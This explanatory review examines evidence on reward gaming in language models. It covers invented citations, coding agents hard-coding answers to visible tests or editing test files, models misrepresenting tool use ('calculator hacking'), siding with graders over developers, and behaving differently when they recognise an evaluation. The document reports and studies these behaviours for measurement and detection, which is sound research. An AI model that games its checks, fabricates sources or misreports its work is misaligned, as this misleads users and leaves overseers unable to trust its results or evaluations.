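On questions with obscure sources, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. But it rose about as fast on questions with well-known sources. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting a difference of the size Naboulsi had planned for. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated difference was then slightly in the opposite direction.

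This result is weaker evidence against gaming than it may seem. A reward that merely favours answers with references also rewards an invented one, whether the real source is famous, obscure or missing, so gaming could increase invented citations evenly across all three cases. Naboulsi's prediction holds only if the model also learns to invent more citations when a question is hard.

Asking for citations had a much larger effect. In post-trained models, it raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34% under the plain prompt to 74%. Asking only for a longer answer raised the share to 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. In the original base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, largely because the models stopped citing anything. But it raised the share from 48% to 72% in Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added later.

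Some of the rise comes from the counting method, because Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if any of its citations was. Suppose a model invents 40% of its references. An answer with one reference then has a 40% chance of containing a fake, and an answer with two has a 64% chance, even though the model invents references at the same rate. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-model data, the odds ratio for the effect fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect.

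Obedience could explain much of what remains. Post-trained models are better at doing what a prompt asks, and a model that supplies two references it cannot check will invent some, even if training never rewarded invention. The study cannot separate obedience from gaming, and Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven".

### Does the fault grow with training?

A habit that earns reward should become more common as training continues. In Naboulsi's models, invented citations became more common, but mostly during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The odds of an invented citation were 10 times the base model's after that stage and 17 times after preference training, and the final stage did not raise them further. The models may have learned from the example answers that a good answer has references, without learning the references themselves.

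The rise from 10 to 17 is consistent with a reward for answers that look well sourced. A reward can influence even the fine-tuning stage through reused example answers, as happened with the goblins at OpenAI.

Growth alone therefore cannot identify the cause. Researchers would have to change the reward and keep everything else the same, as Wen and colleagues did when they trained models on flawed rewards and on true answers. Naboulsi also describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 environments with known loopholes. The model's misbehaviour spread far beyond those environments, yet it looked about as well aligned as before on many of their standard tests. Neither experiment dealt with citations.

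### Does it lean the way the reward favours?

A model that remembers sources poorly can omit a real source or invent one. A reward for answers that look well sourced favours invention, so if a model invents sources much more often than it omits them, that is some evidence of gaming.

To test whether an ordinary reward would create this lean, Naboulsi trained a simple judge on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and journals looked. The judge had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the final OLMo model's answers to the base model's in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because of the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure fell to 51.6% of 904 pairs, and the judge had no preference in 856 of those.

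This shows that a plausible reward would favour the models that invent more citations, but not that the real one did. OpenAI could run a better test on the goblins because it had the actual reward scores. The equivalent test here would be to count how often the answer with more citations won in the preference pairs used to train Tülu.

A model can also tend to add references without any reward for doing so, because it imitates scholarly writing, which is full of them.

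### Can the model do better without the incentive?

Suppose a coding agent hard-codes the answers for 2000 and 2024 when it can see the leap-year tests, but writes the full calendar rule when it can't. It evidently knew the rule, so the hard-coding was not an ordinary error. The comparison is less useful if the agent also fails when it can't see the tests, because it may lack the skill or have a habit that persists where nothing rewards it.

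When a citation is obscure, the better answer is usually to admit not knowing it. When the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of all answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%, so the models could withhold citations at least some of the time. But Naboulsi puts the abstention rate near zero, so many of the answers without citations presumably just left them out.

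Another way to look for unused ability is to examine the model's internal activity. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at spotting invented citations. But a probe trained on citations ranked a random invented citation above a random real one 89% of the time, so some trace of the difference exists inside the model. Naboulsi warns against concluding that the model knows a citation is fake, since a probe can pick up a pattern the model doesn't use.

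An instruction is also a weak way to remove an incentive, because it leaves the results of training in place. Rogero reprints a table from METR in which a model gamed a task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer intended raised it to 95%. A model that does not improve after an instruction may therefore still have been able to do the task.

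### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A model that aims to do what its developer intends behaves the same as one that aims to please its grader, as long as the developer and grader agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, make the two disagree. They train two copies of a model on made-up documents, much as Anthropic taught its model about the 52 invented errors.

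For example, one copy reads that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses single quotation marks. With $R_1$ for the rate in the copy whose grader likes them and $R_2$ for the rate in the other copy, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

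A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

The documents have to describe both parties because models use what they read about one to draw conclusions about the other. In an early version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law preferred a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law and adopted the style.

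To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the measure identified whom each was trained to please. It mostly did, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. In a further experiment on honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then had to break the promise to complete the task.

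| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The method also worked on models that another group had built. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained one. The made-up documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the model seems to have learned a broader tendency to please its grader. In the same comparison on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift increased much less, from 2 points to 15.

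This test gives stronger evidence of cause than the others, because the two copies differ mainly in what they have read about the grader. It shows the model's general tendency on the kind of task tested, not whether a particular answer was gamed. It can also miss gaming entirely, because a model can pick up a rewarded habit without any notion of a grader, and its behaviour would then not change with its beliefs. A result of zero does not clear a model either, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed behaviour. The evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

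Nobody appears to have tried this on citations. One copy of a Tülu model could read that graders count references while users want only verified ones, and another could read that users count references while graders want only verified ones. If the first copy invented more citations, that would be good evidence that the model invents them partly to please graders. If both invented them equally often, obedience or poor memory would become a more likely explanation.

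### Finding the step that won the score

With coding agents, researchers can look for the action that earned the score, such as opening the file of expected answers. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) designed *EvilGenie* to make such actions easy. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the tests and the script that runs them. The agents could read or edit every file in the folder, but the researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025.

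A solution that passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one looks like gaming. Fourteen solutions did this, and human review sorted them as follows:

| Reason for failing a hidden test | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward gaming, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Correct method but too slow | 3 |
| Missed an unusual case | 1 |

Half of the suspects had therefore gamed the tests, and four had made ordinary errors. Those four each failed only one hidden test, which suggests that the number of failures helps distinguish gaming from error. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every test. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a filter that selects only code that passes those tests would have excluded them.

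LLM judges, which read the problem and the final code, did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. But Codex and Claude Code had hard-coded answers to only four of those problems, so GPT-5's true miss rate could still be as high as about 50%. The human reviewers mainly looked at solutions that some detector had already flagged, so any gaming that every detector missed probably went uncounted.

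Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Both agents gamed the tests far more often when honest work could not earn a pass. The faulty problems resemble Naboulsi's questions about works that do not exist, where an honest answer cannot supply the requested reference.

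Faulty tests also make it harder to tell what counts as gaming. One program computed the right answer, then printed it with the arbitrary number of decimals the tests required. GPT-5 called this gaming, but the human reviewers did not. Gemini CLI several times deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, which gained it nothing. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up its own test files.

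Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found a much larger share of suspect solutions in an audit it published in June 2026. Rogero reports that Cursor had an auditor model read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one in 63% of the successful attempts.

If Claude passed 80% of the tasks, close to the best rate OpenAI had reported for this benchmark, it would have solved about 30% by its own reasoning. Its real ability would be between those figures, because it might have solved some of the other tasks without looking up the solutions. Rogero gives no error rate for the auditor. Even if the auditor caught every retrieved solution but wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, the true share of retrieved solutions would still be 59%.

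The audit shows how Claude got its passes, but not whether they were gaming. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug has done the job well. But a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can work out the fix itself, so looking it up defeats the purpose. According to Naboulsi, since August 2026 Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, has given a score of zero to attempts on one coding benchmark that it flags as reward hacking, including those that fetch a reference solution from the web.

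Transcripts do not always include a reason for the model's behavior. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of gaming episodes contained an explicit rationale. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A transcript may not help with an invented citation, because the model simply writes the reference as part of its answer.

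### Three rules for what counts

In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team applies the narrowest rule, under which it counted four gamed runs in 4,352. The rule requires a causal link between a specific action and the grading, and it excludes ordinary errors and unfinished work unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation.

The rule protects against false accusations but is hard to apply to faults that involve no separate action. In some of the team's own training tasks, agents had to interpret images without a working image tool, and they sometimes earned reward for making up plausible answers. The team calls this "false progress" and treats it as a fault in the tasks. Invented citations are much the same, since the model cannot do what the prompt requires and nobody checks the result.

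Rogero's definition is much wider. It covers any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, even without reinforcement learning. One of Rogero's examples is a system that learned to predict pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. Under this definition, invented citations are gaming if they help an answer score well. This is a reasonable way to decide which faults deserve attention, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether changing the reward would help, because a fault that scores well may have a cause other than the reward.

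Published rates of gaming can differ several-fold depending on the definition used. On the EvilGenie problems, GPT-5 as judge flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as gaming under a strict definition, and 25.3% when it also counted shortcuts that solve only part of the problem.

According to Naboulsi, Roth and colleagues (2026) distrust judgements made by reading transcripts afterwards. They argue for building detectable loopholes into the environment so that a program can determine whether an agent used one, as Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench does with its honeypots. This settles whether an agent used a planted loophole, but not whether it used others. It also leaves open whether training taught the agent to use them.

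Naboulsi replies that nobody can plant a citation loophole, because a model can invent a source whenever it is asked for one. Checking the result also means searching the whole published literature, which no self-contained test environment holds. This is a fair objection to requiring planted loopholes for every kind of gaming, but the claim that invented citations are gaming still needs evidence about the reward.

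A training experiment could help show whether the reward caused a model to invent citations. After supervised fine-tuning, a developer would train two copies of the same model, one with a reward based on the number of references and the other with a reward that penalises references that a lookup shows to be fake. If the first copy invented many more references than the second, the reward would have caused the difference. If both invented them equally often, the cause would more likely be poor memory or obedience to requests for references.

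Invented citations are so common that sample size would not be a serious obstacle. Distinguishing a rate of 57% from 50% takes about 800 answers per copy, by the earlier formula for comparing two rates. The developer would also have to repeat the training several times, since two copies trained on the same reward can turn out differently by chance.

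## A forecast of misbehaviour checked after release

Naboulsi tested predictions about open models in an experiment, whereas OpenAI has tested predictions about a model that the public was using. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it forecast how often the model would misbehave in ChatGPT in each of 20 ways, and it later counted how often the model did. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who all work at OpenAI, call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

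### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers picked random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model that GPT-5.4 was to replace. They deleted everything after each chosen message, including GPT-5.2's reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply.

GPT-5 Thinking judged the new replies, using separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, it judged GPT-5.4's replies in about 700,000 real conversations using the same instructions, and the share it flagged was the observed rate.

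Eleven of the 20 kinds are harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, and for these the judge also reads the model's private reasoning. For example, if a user asks for the prices of three hotels and the model looks up one but reports three, the judge should flag the reply for misrepresenting the model's work.

The messages come from ordinary use, so tasks that might lead a model to cheat appear about as often as they do in practice, unlike in a testbed, where loopholes are planted.

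The main forecasts, however, exclude OpenAI's coding agent Codex, software that uses the models through the API, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Leaving out Codex matters because most of the evidence on reward gaming comes from coding agents. Each simulation also covers only one reply, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several.

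### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The table shows six of the 20 kinds, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
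| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table is the best. The rate of misreported tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it makes a model look safer than it is.

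It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This forecast came within a factor of two of the observed rate for 13 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its median error was about 1.5-fold, the same as the simulation's. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. Most of that correlation comes from some kinds of misbehaviour always being far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the outcomes is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

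OpenAI had registered a formal comparison in advance. It scores a forecast $p$ against an observed rate $q$ with the loss

$$L = -\big[\,q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where lower is better. Misses on common behaviours count most. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and added more loss than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. Averaged over all 20 kinds, the simulation's loss was slightly higher than that of assuming no change.

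To test whether such a difference could be chance, the researchers considered every combination of keeping or reversing the winner in each category. If the two methods were equally good, all of these combinations would be equally likely. The simulation's advantage was at least as large as in the real result in 66% of them ($p = 0.66$), so the data do not show that the simulation forecasts better overall than assuming no change.

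The simulation seems better at predicting the direction of change than Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test set made of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts 7.

Nine of those 13 changes belong to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers simulated when the outcomes already existed. Three of the older set's six misses concern extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. This makes it useless for forecasting extremism, but it did not predict a change in the wrong direction. Without those three, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the older set 7 times. If small changes count too, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the older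 set 16 times. The older set does not cover dishonesty, so none of these comparisons involves anything like reward gaming.

Williams and colleagues also note that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. A developer could not use this grouping before a release, because nobody knows then which rates will change that much.

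### Revised after release

OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March. By 20 April it had made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, keeping the same categories, tests and measurement period. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found and corrected two errors. The table gives the $p$-value for each comparison at each stage, where a small value favours the simulation.

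| Version | Against assuming no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation passed neither test at the usual 5% standard with the original forecasts. The revised forecasts beat the older test set, but by then the model had been in public use for more than six weeks. Even without looking at the outcome data, staff had already heard things about the model, so the revised forecasts are weaker evidence than forecasts filed before the release.

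Revising did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, further from the observed rate of 63.4.

One of the two errors had made the older test set's forecasts look worse than they were. The other was a typing mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, the baseline for predicting GPT-5.4's rate, as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation forecast a rate of 127 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 322. The forecast was closer than the mistyped baseline but much further off than the correct one.

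Both corrections counted against the researchers' method. They published the results from all three stages and warned that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. If a user asked for 18% of 2,450, the model might enter the calculation in the browser, get 441 and present the answer as something it had looked up. The answer is right, so the user has no reason to complain, even though the model misrepresented how it got it.

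OpenAI calls this a form of reward hacking, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour the company measured in GPT-5.1. Neither the paper nor the announcement describes the reward that taught it. The announcement refers to an earlier discussion, and the GPT-5.4 system card lists what seems to be the same behaviour under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". For the goblins, OpenAI published a comparison of reward scores for outputs with and without the habit. The June publications contain nothing similar for calculator hacking, so they show that the behaviour occurred and how often the judges flagged it, but not that a reward caused it.

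The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it roughly tripled to 35.2. A sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 12 cases at the forecast rate and about 250 at the observed rate. In the system card, OpenAI had taken its estimates as a sign that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misbehaviour. Calculator hacking remained rare even after the increase.

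The researchers later ran an automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it identified calculator hacking as a new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that the audit would have found this behaviour before the release. They find this encouraging but call the evidence limited, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour and they already knew what there was to find.

This is also the only test of an assumption behind another forecast, which was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The audit found nothing new, and OpenAI counts the forecast as correct, assuming the audit never misses a kind of misalignment that appears at least ten times.

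### Simulated tools and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users have started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one more replay. After the release, they cut GPT-5.4's own conversations at a user message and had GPT-5.4 reply again inside the simulator. This gives three rates: the forecast $F$, the replay $S$ and the rate in real use $O$. The forecast error is then the product of two parts:

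$$\frac{F}{O} = \underbrace{\frac{F}{S}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S}{O}}_{\text{simulated environment}}$$

The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulator, so only the users' messages differ. The replay and real use share the model and the kind of messages but differ in environment. The errors from these two differences can cancel. If the rate were 10 in the forecast, 5 in the replay and 10 in real use, the forecast would be exactly right even though each difference changed the rate by a factor of two.

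For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. If changed traffic accounts for at most that much of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, the simulator accounts for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is plausible because calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, but the next forecast will have to test it. OpenAI made such estimates again for GPT-5.5, according to that model's system card.

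Changes in traffic also matter, because the GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and the outcomes for GPT-5.4 come from 12 to 26 March. For the typical category, the flag rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

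Forecasts from older traffic are less accurate, but they can still be useful to people outside the company. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly picked which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, and without it the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be chance.

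Coding agents are harder to simulate, because a single task may involve hundreds of actions on files and network services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own staff. This simulator could look at the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, and a database of past tool results, and had read-only access to network services.

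A judge then tried to tell a real continuation of a session from a simulated one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. The paper also contains forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, which OpenAI expected to be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it gives no later count to check them against.

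### The same judge both times

The same judges flag both the simulated and the real replies in every comparison, so a match between forecast and outcome shows that they flag both equally often, but not that the flags are right.

For example, a judge might catch half of the real cases and wrongly flag 30 clean replies in every 100,000. If a model misbehaves in 20 replies per 100,000, the judge will flag 10 of them and 30 clean ones, or 40 in all. A good simulator will also produce 40 flagged replies, so the forecast will match the measured rate even though both are twice the true rate. If the next model misbehaves in 60 replies per 100,000, the judge will flag 30 of them and 30 clean ones, so a threefold increase will look like a 50% increase.

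Misses are harder to find. To detect dishonesty, the judge relies on the model's written reasoning. If a later model no longer mentioned in its reasoning that it had made something up, the flag rate would fall both in the simulator and in real use, and the forecast would still match the observed rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate judges and readable reasoning. The judges also come from the same company as the models they grade, so the two may share blind spots.

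In reply to this concern, the researchers say they reused judges OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, and they cite the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to the card, people agreed with the factual-accuracy judge on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people had. This is reasonable support for using the judge to measure how often a model gets facts wrong.

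It is weaker support for the forecasts. The category of fabricated facts instead covers statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates they are not. The rates are also so low that wrongly flagging 1 clean reply in 5,000 would account for more than half of a judge's 35 flags per 100,000. Agreement of 75% on a sample of claims cannot rule out an error rate that small.

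OpenAI's system cards include examples of judges making mistakes. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that a manual check of apparent failures on images related to self-harm found false alarms. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score on hate content to requests to translate offensive text, and its policies allow such translations.

Two measurements of the same model can also differ. The December card reports that GPT-5.2's rate of deception in real traffic was 1.6%, measured with monitors that read its reasoning. In the forecasting paper, GPT-5.2's rates for the eight kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour add up to 0.95%, counting a reply twice if it shows two of them. The two figures come from different samples of traffic and use somewhat different definitions, but they differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is more than the typical error of the forecasts.

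Part of this would be easy to check. Reviewers could read all of the about 250 cases flagged as calculator hacking to see how many flags are right. A program could also search the tool records for browser requests that contain only arithmetic, without using a judge. Neither check would find cases in other categories that the judges missed.

### Do models game less when they recognise a test?

Deployment simulation avoids a problem with testbeds, which is that models can often recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether records of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional evaluation they tried. The evaluations were often recognisable by their formatting, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

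The model thought about how it was being overseen or graded in 76% of the reward hacking evaluation runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Testbeds will underestimate gaming in real use if a model games less when it suspects a test, and overestimate it if the model tries harder to please a grader it knows is there. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that awareness of being evaluated undermines the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless developers deal with it.

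In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) of Anthropic tested whether realism matters. They used Petri, the automated tester that Treutlein and colleagues had used to look for saboteurs. Petri gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bug to fix, with a test that no honest fix could pass and an explicit instruction not to change the tests. In the more realistic version, Petri could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of inventing its own.

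A judge compared each audit with real sessions and had to say which was real. It mistook the audit for a real session 4.6% of the time when Petri invented everything, and 32.8% of the time when Petri had the real materials. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for gaming tests, the rate rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large.

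This is mildly reassuring for coding testbeds, though the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Each version had 50 audits, built from five scenarios. If Sonnet 4.5 gamed about half of them, the comparison would reliably detect only a change of at least roughly 28 percentage points. The judge could still spot the audit about two times in three, so the experiment does not show what the model would do if it could not tell. Sonnet 4.5 was the tester and the judge of reward hacking as well as the model under test. Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain they are being audited.

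Better materials did not help much when the situation looked suspicious. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, the audit almost never passed for real use, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests. A model may therefore behave in some real situations as if it were being tested.

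### Why testbeds disagree about capable models

Results from published testbeds conflict on whether more capable models game their rewards more. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so every pass is a sign of cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more often. SpecBench, described earlier, found that stronger models' scores fell less from visible to hidden tests, which suggests that they gamed the visible ones less.

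Both can be right, because they measure different parts of the same rate. A model mostly has a reason to game a task when it cannot earn the reward honestly, so the rate of gaming is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{gaming}) \approx \Pr(\text{honest work fails}) \times \Pr(\text{gaming} \mid \text{honest work fails})$$

ImpossibleBench uses tasks that can't be solved properly, so it measures how often a model games a task it can't solve. In SpecBench, a stronger model can also score well by solving more tasks properly, which leaves fewer unsolved tasks to game. Suppose a weak model can't properly solve 60% of tasks and games 20% of those, while a strong model can't properly solve 20% and games half of those. The strong model games impossible tasks more often, 50% against 20%, but ordinary tasks slightly less often, 10% against 12%.

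Neither testbed can supply the share of requests that a released model cannot complete honestly, since that depends on what users ask for. To estimate it, a developer could replay a random sample of recent coding requests with the new model and ask experts to judge how many it could not complete honestly. Multiplying that share by the rate of gaming on impossible tasks would give the forecast. If people decided which sessions were gamed, an audit of real sessions after release would then check the forecast against something other than the same judge's flags.
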